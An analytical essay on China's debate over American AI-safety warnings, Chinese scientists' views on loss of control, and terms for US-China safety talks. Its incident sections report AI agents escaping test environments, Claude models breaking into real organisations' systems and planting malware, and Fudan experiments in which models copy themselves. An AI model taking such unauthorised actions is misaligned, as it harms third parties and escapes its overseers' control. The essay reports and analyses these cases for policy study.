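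Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that the case exposed flaws in America's closed approach to AI. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that international cooperation is essential because the risks cross borders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a related American fear that such safety filters will drive customers to Chinese rivals. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, seems to accept the danger but distrust the American remedy. He said in July that China and the United States could work together to monitor and respond to risks, and warned in September that audits would slow competitors more than leaders.

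Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, uses the incident in much the same way, saying it shows how capable autonomous agents have become and how important international cooperation is when AI fails unexpectedly. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because Hugging Face used a model that anyone could download, and nobody in China had to agree to help or even know about it. The episode is a good argument for open-weight models, which Washington was then thinking of restricting, but it is little evidence about the value of talks between governments.

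On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company added a fourth case in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic at first treated the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software in a public repository and got into a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.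 A second model stopped once it realised where it was, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute does not sell models, although a reader of Li Yan might point out that Britain belongs to the club.

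These cases show loss of control on a small scale. AI systems did things their developers had not intended, and other organisations had to deal with the results. The cases are much weaker evidence for CICIR's fear of nuclear and biological trouble, and weaker still for existential risk. In all the company tests, the companies had asked the models to practise cyberattacks without their normal safeguards. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and no attempt to hide anything.

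### What a rival's warning is worth

A bad motive cannot make a warning false, but it does make the warning less informative. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows by how much.

Suppose a Chinese reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk from frontier AI is serious. An American company then warns that it is. If the risk is real, the company is 90 per cent likely to give this warning. But it also has commercial and political reasons to do so, so it is 60 per cent likely to give the same warning if the risk isn't real. Now imagine 100 worlds that fit this description. The risk is serious in 20 of them, and the company gives its warning in 18 of those. In the other 80 the risk is not serious, and the company warns anyway in 48. The reader who hears the warning is in one of 66 worlds, and the risk is serious in 18 of them:

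(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

So the warning has raised the reader's belief from 20 to about 27 per cent, which is not much.

Now suppose the news comes from a researcher with nothing to gain, who is 70 per cent likely to report a danger if the risk is serious and 10 per cent likely if it isn't. The report is then right in 14 worlds and a false alarm in 8, so belief in a serious risk rises to 14 out of 22, or about 64 per cent. The researcher is less likely than the company to report a real danger, but the report is stronger evidence because the researcher so rarely raises a false alarm. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 for the company and 7 for the researcher.

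If the sceptics could show that the company would give its warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio in the same calculation would be 1, and the reader's belief in the danger would stay at 20 per cent. The warning would be worthless as evidence, but that would not be a reason to think AI safe. Belief would fall below 20 per cent only if the company were more likely to warn about a false danger than about a real one, and the sceptics have not explained why it would be.

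It also limits how much support proponents can draw from a long list of American warnings. Five independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise belief from 20 to about 65 per cent. But companies that compete in the same market and lobby the same government share many of the same motives, so their warnings are not independent, and the fifth may add very little. A similar finding from a Chinese laboratory would be more useful, since the laboratory would not share those motives.

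The real disagreement between the sceptics and the proponents is about the 60 per cent. If selling AI were enough to make a company warn about it, we would expect AI companies to give similar warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which risk, regulation or restrictions accounted for five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive in 2026, but only 0.6 in every 1,000 from OpenAI and its chief executive. This suggests that commercial interest alone does not explain the warnings. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic has made safety its brand and therefore gains more from alarm than OpenAI does.

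### Admissions that embarrass a company

The July and September disclosures seem more credible than ordinary warnings because companies don't usually publicize that their products have broken into other people's computers. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before OpenAI publicly said whose models were responsible. Anthropic had to admit that its pre-release checks had missed the problem and that its first explanation had been too favorable to its model.

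Sceptics can fairly reply that the same admission can both embarrass a company and advertise it. In its statement about the attack, OpenAI calls it a case of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invites security teams to apply for access to its models. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the American AI critic Gary Marcus writes of the earlier alarm over Mythos that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the company said the model was too dangerous to release, and that two months later it added some guardrails and released it.

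A disclosure can also support a request for regulation. Anthropic cites the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as one reason it supports pacing frontier AI development. It published this on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay.

But the warnings have also hurt Anthropic. On 11 June Amodei published an essay on AI policy, and the next day the US Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring this about by talking about danger. The loss of foreign customers counts against the idea that the warnings are only advertising. But to a Chinese reader, the episode will also look like a warning about AI that ended with foreigners losing access to it, which supports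 the charge that such warnings serve, in effect, to contain China.

Embarrassing disclosures therefore probably fall between the two cases in the calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company is 60 per cent likely to make such an admission when the risk is serious and 20 per cent likely when it isn't. A reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious would then rise from 20 to about 43 per cent. OpenAI's admission may deserve a little more weight than Anthropic's because it was less voluntary. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less freedom to choose a story that suited it.

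Nobody involved was completely disinterested. Hugging Face depends on openly published models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved the company's long-held belief that AI safety needs openness. METR is the kind of evaluator that Amodei wants inside every frontier company. But these interests mostly affect the lessons each party drew. The victim, the company responsible and the outside investigators all agree that the attack happened, and they would not all have gained from inventing it.

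Sceptics' own confidence in Chinese AI gives them a reason to worry, even if they discount all of this testimony. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, as Hu Xijin believes, Chinese laboratories will soon be testing systems as capable as the ones that got out, and they may make the same mistakes.

Xiao's September essay adds a danger that does not depend on American honesty either. She warns that when trust is low, a government could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not say who was behind it, and OpenAI did not publicly identify the source for another five days. If the models had looked for their exam answers on a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would have seen what looked like an attack from the United States, and they would have needed someone in Washington who could quickly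 tell them it was an accident.

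## The reply that Chinese scientists hold the same concern

A Chinese reader who discounts every American warning might still listen to a Chinese scientist. If researchers in Beijing and Shanghai have reached the same worry through their own work and told Chinese audiences about it, the worry can't be only a foreign tactic. These researchers also no longer have to take all their examples from America. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

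Proponents seldom make this argument explicitly. The scientists mostly discussed AI without mentioning containment, so the reply is an inference from what they said and to whom. The audience matters because a Chinese scholar who warns foreigners about extinction may only be telling them what they want to hear. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The essay describes it as unlikely that such remarks are meant to fool outsiders. It was responding to Westerners who suspect that Chinese safety concern is for show, a suspicion similar to the containment charge but with the two sides reversed.

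### What the scientists said, and to whom

In 2015, seven years before the chip controls, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could equal or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one and thought it might be able to improve itself repeatedly. He was mostly hopeful, though he admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do. By then he was a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory.

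Huang also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which some people in China suspected was meant to stop everyone else from advancing. He has since said that it is better to speed up defences, comparing this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear for being too sharp. Logogram points out that his own laboratory has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, came to the subject from a different direction. He thinks that systems built on neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and that this makes them hard to control long before they become very intelligent. In a 2022 speech at Wuzhen, in eastern China, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains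 so rudimentary". His examples were biased algorithms and faked videos, so he was describing a smaller problem than human extinction. (He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.)

Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing and belongs to the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, goes much further. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum, an international conference in Beijing, that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, and that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe. *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed") reported his remarks to Chinese readers. It appeared on Guancha, the same news site that complained in September about China being dragged into the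 American argument over slowing down.

Zeng had told the United Nations Security Council almost the same thing three years earlier, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, and its memo includes only encouraging statements. Zeng's consistency is still useful evidence, because he has given diplomats and Chinese readers the same message.

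Zeng's most important domestic appearance was in the *People's Daily*, which published his conversation with one of its commentators on 9 January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). In the English excerpts, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues that developers should not lower safety barriers for fear of weakening a model. He expects that rewarding models according to people's feedback, the usual way of teaching them human values, will fail with superintelligence. He says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and that "it is better to slow down a bit".

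Zeng, a Chinese scientist, recommended slowing down in the Communist Party's own newspaper eight months before Amodei's essay. This is evidence against the view that slowing down is an American idea designed to hurt China. Still, Zeng's version was much easier for a Chinese reader to accept, because he asked for global cooperation through an international institution and didn't mention keeping chips from anyone.

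The evidence for Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the group, is weaker. MIRI quotes a June 2025 report in the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, in which Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. The report shows that he holds the concern, but it is less useful as evidence of what he tells mainland readers.

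### Xue Lan on falling behind

Xue Lan's interview with the *People's Daily*, published at the end of July 2026, comes closest to the feelings behind the containment claim. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese public affairs, published an English translation. Discussing with his interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, why Europeans and Americans are gloomier about AI than Chinese people, Xue suggested that Western societies remember how painful the earlier industrial revolutions were, whereas new technologies reached China only after they had matured.

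Yang asked whether China's collective memory was shaped more by a fear of falling behind. Xue said "that concern certainly exists," but that China is now in the leading group and so has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did in the first two industrial revolutions.

Xue did not mention chip controls or say that his readers were wrong to suspect the Americans, but his remark bears on their suspicion. Someone who fears being left behind will naturally hear a call for caution as an attempt to keep them behind. If China is already among the leaders, it has less reason to suspect this, and it will meet new dangers as early as anyone else. Confidence in China's position does not always remove the suspicion, however. Hu Xijin, the nationalist commentator, is just as confident as Xue but concludes that the Americans want a slowdown because China has almost caught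 up.

Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, until nobody can know how capable it will become. He called this "a stage that must be avoided". When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue explained the danger but did not say yes or no.

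An interview like this may not show what the speaker himself thinks. Some Chinese intellectuals repeat messages they have been told to promote, but Logogram argues that they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. Xue spoke only days after Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI, and he praised Xi's foresight, so he was partly explaining official policy. Zeng's January conversation came before that speech and is probably better evidence of what a scientist thinks for himself.

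### Tests in Chinese laboratories

Chinese researchers have also run experiments to look for the dangers. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They took two open-weight models, one from the American company Meta and one from China's Alibaba, connected them to software that let them operate a computer, and told them to copy themselves. An attempt counted as a success if it produced a separate, working copy. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In a larger study in 2025, the Fudan group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

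The Fudan researchers pointed out that OpenAI and Google had rated their own leading models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication. Researchers at a Chinese university were therefore warning of a danger that American companies had rated as low, and their worst example was a Chinese model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans invented the danger and Chinese scientists are repeating it.

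The experiments were easier than the title suggests, because the researchers asked the models to copy themselves, the models had access to the necessary files, and no one tried to stop them. To escape from a company, a model would have to get its files past the company's security and then find a computer powerful enough to run on. More worryingly, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 without being told to.

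Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, took a broader approach in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report on tests in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The researchers defined a yellow line and a red line for each area. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for ordinary use with monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses the red line, its developers should suspend development or deployment.

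No model crossed a red line. All stayed green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed green for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) reached yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The researchers could not rule out a yellow rating for most models on biological and chemical risks.

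These results are undramatic, so it is harder to accuse the laboratory of copying American alarm. They also predate the models that broke out of test environments in 2026. In an update early that year, the laboratory added harder cyberattack scenarios and tests of agents that change their own memory and tools.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has a rule that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, but he can't impose it on anyone else. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before their release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging its competitors.

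Concordia AI's figures for 2026 suggest that the field is growing. By its count, the number of Chinese papers on AI safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results for their models, while the other five reported none. The rise in papers would mean more if we knew how fast Chinese AI research as a whole had grown over the same ten months.

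Inside the companies, the concern seems much weaker. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection as Triolo, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Some of them are even pursuing what Xue wants to avoid. Zhipu hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. So Chinese researchers at universities and state laboratories share the concern, but the companies building the strongest Chinese models mostly don't act as if they do. (One could say something similar about several American companies.)

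### What officials have conceded

The Chinese government put loss of control into an official document before these tests appeared. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw an AI safety framework that said it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. An expanded version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that a new principle, "preventing loss of control", was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

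These frameworks describe the danger as a future possibility. The more specific rules of 2026 deal with a more immediate problem. In May the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, according to The Straits Times. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A company could follow these guidelines without believing that AI might ever threaten humanity.

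In his opening speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and always keep AI under human control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi also distinguished risks that arise within AI systems from risks that follow from their use. Arcesati thinks this distinction may point to a worry about flaws in the models.

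Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about models whose goals differ from their developers' goals. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a political explanation. When Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, China needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

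Two days later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary explaining the speech to readers at home, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the fine horse of AI run both fast and steadily"). The commentator named three risks: biased algorithms, people seeing only opinions they already hold, and misuse of data. The commentator also wrote that artificial barriers to technology would increase risk, thus accepting a need for safety and using it to argue against American restrictions.

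After the attack on Hugging Face, the same website went further by publishing Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. He blamed American policy for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety, and cited the attack as proof. In August, Meng Fanzhe drew a similar lesson in the *People's Daily* commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Mastering the fine horse of AI"), arguing that governance had fallen behind the technology and that open models like the Chinese one Hugging Face used make everyone safer. Both writers accept that the danger is real, but neither credits the Americans with warning about it.

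State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency, raised a different concern in an essay on 13 September. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as American models that could seriously endanger the computer systems China's essential services depend on, The Straits Times reports. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) adds that he reportedly saw an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

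Chen's essay gives proponents strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic was merely advertising, because a minister with good reason to distrust the company took its model's abilities seriously. But the danger he described comes from an American weapon and from political instability at home, and would exist even if Mythos always did exactly what its owners wanted. His essay therefore supports strengthening China's defences at least as strongly as it supports talks.

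On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an article in *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and so endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

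The Party press has also published the opposite view. In June, Yang Jianlei argued in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?") that panic about machines replacing humans is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The article ran in *Hongqi Wengao*, a journal that appears on *Qiushi*'s website. Yang describes AI as a tool with no will of its own and writes that China's main problems are its dependence on foreign high-end chips and its habit of following other countries' innovations. The Party seems to allow both positions, which makes it harder to claim either that Zeng and Xue are simply reciting a line or that the leadership agrees with them.

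### Whether the worry came from abroad

A sceptic could accept that all these people are sincere and still say that they learned the worry from Americans. A good deal of evidence supports this. Huang ended his 2015 article with a line from Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, and his 2021 paper sorted the risks roughly as Western researchers already did. Zhou worked at IBM in the United States for over a decade. Zeng signed both the Future of Life Institute's letter and the American Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Even the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" translates a phrase that the British mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965.

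Zhong's article is the clearest example. To show that AI might get out of control, Zhong cites Elon Musk and the Canadian scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. Zhong illustrates the danger with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. A Chinese reader who distrusts foreign warnings would find little else in the article to support the claim.

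Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, came to the question by a different route. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) ("Answering the questions of the AI age"), published in August in a Party journal in Jiangsu province, he asks whether people can keep their place in the world next to something more intelligent than they are. He argues that AI learns from what people have written, so it will reflect the control, deception, hatred and war in human relations, and that people's relationship with it will be "complex and dangerous" until they treat each other better. Tang draws on Marx and on *jianshi* (见识), a kind of insight that goes beyond logic, and does not rely on work from American laboratories. His argument is philosophical, though, and does not estimate how likely a disaster is.

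The origin of an idea matters less than whether the people who adopted it have checked it. Chinese physicists learned quantum mechanics from Europeans, and Beijing doesn't treat it as a Western plot. If Chinese scientists had only read Bostrom and agreed with him, their agreement would add little. But the Fudan and Shanghai researchers borrowed the questions and ran their own tests, partly on Chinese models, and they might have found nothing. Their results are therefore separate evidence for the smaller claims, such as that some models can copy themselves or deceive people. No experiment has shown that AI will cause human extinction, and on that question Chinese and Western scientists mostly rely on the same arguments.

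### When *anquan* means political security

The word *anquan* raises a different doubt, about whether the concern is the same. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, examined a safety standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions that one of the standard's drafters helped write treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

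Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, and some Western researchers took it as a sign that the two countries were coming to agree. Ten of the companies also contributed to this standard. In his analysis, Alex Colville concludes that the companies probably used "safety" in largely the same sense as the standard. In Shanghai, people close to the regulators likewise described safety to Graylin in terms of security and control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with them and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists has better prospects.

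This objection is strong against broad statements, because when an official says that AI must be safe and controllable, a foreigner can't tell whether the official means a runaway agent or a chatbot that discusses Taiwan. It is much weaker against the experiments, since a model that copies itself hasn't broken any rule about socialist values. It also doesn't explain the 2025 commentary or the November *Qiushi* article, which both refer to human survival.

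The two kinds of concern may also support each other. A French analysis, Puel (2026), *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from keeping the Party in control. A party that wants to control everything important has reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Triolo thinks the meaning of *anquan* is starting to widen from public order to include loss of control. He also reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

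### What Chinese concern says about Americans

If the scientists' concern is sincere, well founded and about the right thing, it would show that a person can worry about AI without wanting to hold China back, since Zeng and Xue presumably don't want that. It would also refute the crudest version of the charge about motives, that Americans invented the danger. But it can't show why any particular American raises the subject, because that person could share the concern and also stand to gain from raising it.

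Believing that AI is dangerous can even make a Chinese reader more suspicious of Western safety concern. Several developers told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because a laboratory short of it will cut corners on testing. These companies have other reasons to want more chips, but their argument only works for someone who thinks safety testing matters.

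The reply is also not enough, on its own, to justify talks with Washington. Xue told the *People's Daily* that there was little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance at present, and that this made China's leadership all the more important. He then recommended the new Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. A Chinese reader could agree with everything he said about loss of control and decide that China should address it at home and with friendly countries. Proponents of talks also have to argue that American accidents can affect China, and that an agreement with the United States need not prevent China from catching up.

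## Setting terms under which safety talks would not hold China back

A Chinese reader can believe that AI is dangerous and that an American accident could hurt China, and still expect that an agreement with Washington would hold China back. In a third reply to the containment claim, proponents of talks address this worry by describing the kind of talks China could join without falling further behind, and the demands it should refuse. They don't claim that Americans would never misuse safety talks.

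Good terms should protect China whether or not the Americans are sincere, so proponents of talks can ask for them without settling the question of motive. The proponents don't present their terms as an answer to the containment charge. This reply is inferred from the terms themselves, some of which would have little point if containment were not a concern.

### Cai Cuihong's three principles

Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, gives the fullest set of terms. Cai Cuihong is a professor of international relations at Fudan, and the essay appeared in English in *China Daily* on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. She starts from the United States' lead in frontier models, advanced chips, cloud platforms and systems for evaluating models, which she thinks it is turning into power over the rules. China, she writes, "will not accept being folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment,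 technology review or compliance that the United States defines alone. She then sets out three principles for cooperation.

Her first principle is reciprocity. The two countries could compare how they classify risks, report incidents, evaluate models, detect deepfakes and trace where content came from. China could also support common formats for evaluations, so that testers in Shanghai and San Francisco could read each other's results. But it could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, and it would not let safety evaluation become a pretext for intrusive audits of a model's weights (its trained parameters), its training data or its core engineering details. A rival would want these to copy the model, and an American laboratory would presumably refuse to show them to a Chinese inspector too.

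Cai also wants to limit what the talks cover. She accepts as topics cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as security matters. Her most direct answer to the sceptics is to agree that safety can become an excuse for almost any restriction, and to propose preventing this by listing the topics in advance.

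The last principle is openness to other countries. Cai wants roles for the United Nations, international standards bodies and groups such as BRICS, and she wants developing countries to help write the rules. This would appeal to those countries, but it would also protect China. In talks between two governments, the one with stronger models and better tests has an advantage. A larger group would give China more allies, and an American standard would need more support to become the international standard.

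Cai wrote this for foreigners, so it could be a polite version of a harsher view. Her comments to Chinese readers three months later are consistent with it. In an interview with the news site Guancha, which Fudan University has published in English, she said that the Biden administration had explicitly aimed its semiconductor controls at the development of frontier AI capability. So at home she agrees with the sceptics that the chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but she still favours safety talks.

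By August, Cai's terms had become more specific. *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (Cai, 2026) proposes work at three levels. Officials would improve emergency communication for when hospitals, power grids, water systems, banks or civil aviation are attacked or fail. Regulators would seek basic compatibility between the two countries' terms, thresholds and procedures for testing large models and classifying serious incidents. Both countries would help developing countries through the UN without asking for political loyalty in return.

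Asking for compatible "thresholds" goes further than anything in the May essay. Two laboratories can use the same test and still disagree about which score makes a model dangerous. The threshold determines whether a company has to delay a release, so it is the part of a safety standard that could hold China back. Cai doesn't ask for identical thresholds, though, or explain how far apart compatible ones could be.

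### What Xiao and Sun would discuss

Xiao Qian gives a more detailed agenda in her September essay. She takes her three categories from the International AI Safety Report, which was written by experts from many countries. That makes it a sensible choice for a Chinese scholar who worries about American definitions.

She starts with misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal groups, where she sees the best chance of early cooperation. The two governments could agree on which kinds of infrastructure deserve special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would accept. They could also make their watermarks for AI-generated content readable by each other's systems, and work together against deepfakes and fraud. This part of her agenda overlaps most with what Bessent wanted in May.

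Xiao includes model evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, incident reporting, risk classification and responsible release practices under malfunctions. A joint technical working group would meet regularly. She also wants places, online or in third countries, where Chinese and American researchers can disagree openly without worrying about trouble travelling afterwards. She describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier risks and governments have the power to act on it. A meeting between diplomats who don't know how the models work would therefore achieve little.

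Her third category, systemic risks, includes the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs and education. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive category and the easiest one in which to show goodwill. She is probably right, but these subjects have the least to do with the containment claim. A sceptic who fears American inspectors has no reason to object to a seminar on retraining workers, and would learn little from its success.

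Across the categories, Xiao proposes that the relevant agencies name emergency contacts for AI incidents, who could later become part of a fuller crisis system. Nothing on her list would limit how powerful a Chinese model could be. Testing before release and responsible release practices come closest, because they could delay a model.

Sun Chenghao, her colleague at CISS, would build on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt its principle of human control, and extending the principle to other strategic weapons. Sun would also make the principle more precise by having experts divide a nuclear weapons system, and the conflicts in which a country might use it, into separate steps and decisions, and look for the risk that AI adds at each one. He considers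 a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks some uses may bring benefits, so the two countries need to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

Outside the military field, Sun proposes shared tiers of risk, talks about unemployment, joint projects on problems such as disaster warning and infectious disease, and discussion of who is responsible when AI causes harm. He hopes that a focus on risk will help the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He is slightly bolder in the Chinese version of his essay, published in the Chinese edition of the CISS report. In English he proposes making the nuclear understanding multilateral, while in Chinese he hopes for multilateral norms that are more inclusive and more binding. Sun is therefore willing to tell Chinese readers that China should accept binding rules, at least on a subject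 where it already agrees with the rules.

These agendas are more technical than the one that two other Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, published in a Chinese magazine in January 2024, four months before the Geneva meeting. Their article, which CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, proposes a common text on principles, exchanges about domestic regulation, and cooperation against crime and terrorism. They thought the idea that AI would exterminate humanity had "a certain color of science fiction". They still wanted the two governments to respond to public worry about loss of control, but did not list it among the practical topics. Cai, Xiao and Sun all include loss of control, or something close to it, in their 2026 agendas.

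Export controls, by contrast, have become less prominent in these proposals. Wang and Zhu listed avoiding the misuse of export controls as an area where the two countries could cooperate, but Cai, Xiao and Sun don't propose it as a topic for the talks. Xiao mentions new restrictions only to say that they should not be imposed just before a meeting.

### Whether chips belong in the talks

Greer kept the US chip and equipment controls out of the September talks, so for now the American side is not negotiating over them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

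MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), two American writers at the Brookings Institution, defend the separation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining. They write that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Discussing chips would make this more likely. They apply the same rule to Washington, which they say should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, a position very close to Cai's second principle.

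Other Americans would link chip controls to safety talks, but in opposite ways. According to Domino Theory, a news site, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants to tighten them during the talks. He argues that a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Chinese sceptics fear just this outcome, that American standards will become everyone's.

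Mallaby's exchange of safety measures for chips sounds attractive for China, but it would treat safety as a favour to the United States, when the proponents' whole case is that China needs it too. A later American president could also cut off the chips, and China could not take back what American inspectors had already learned.

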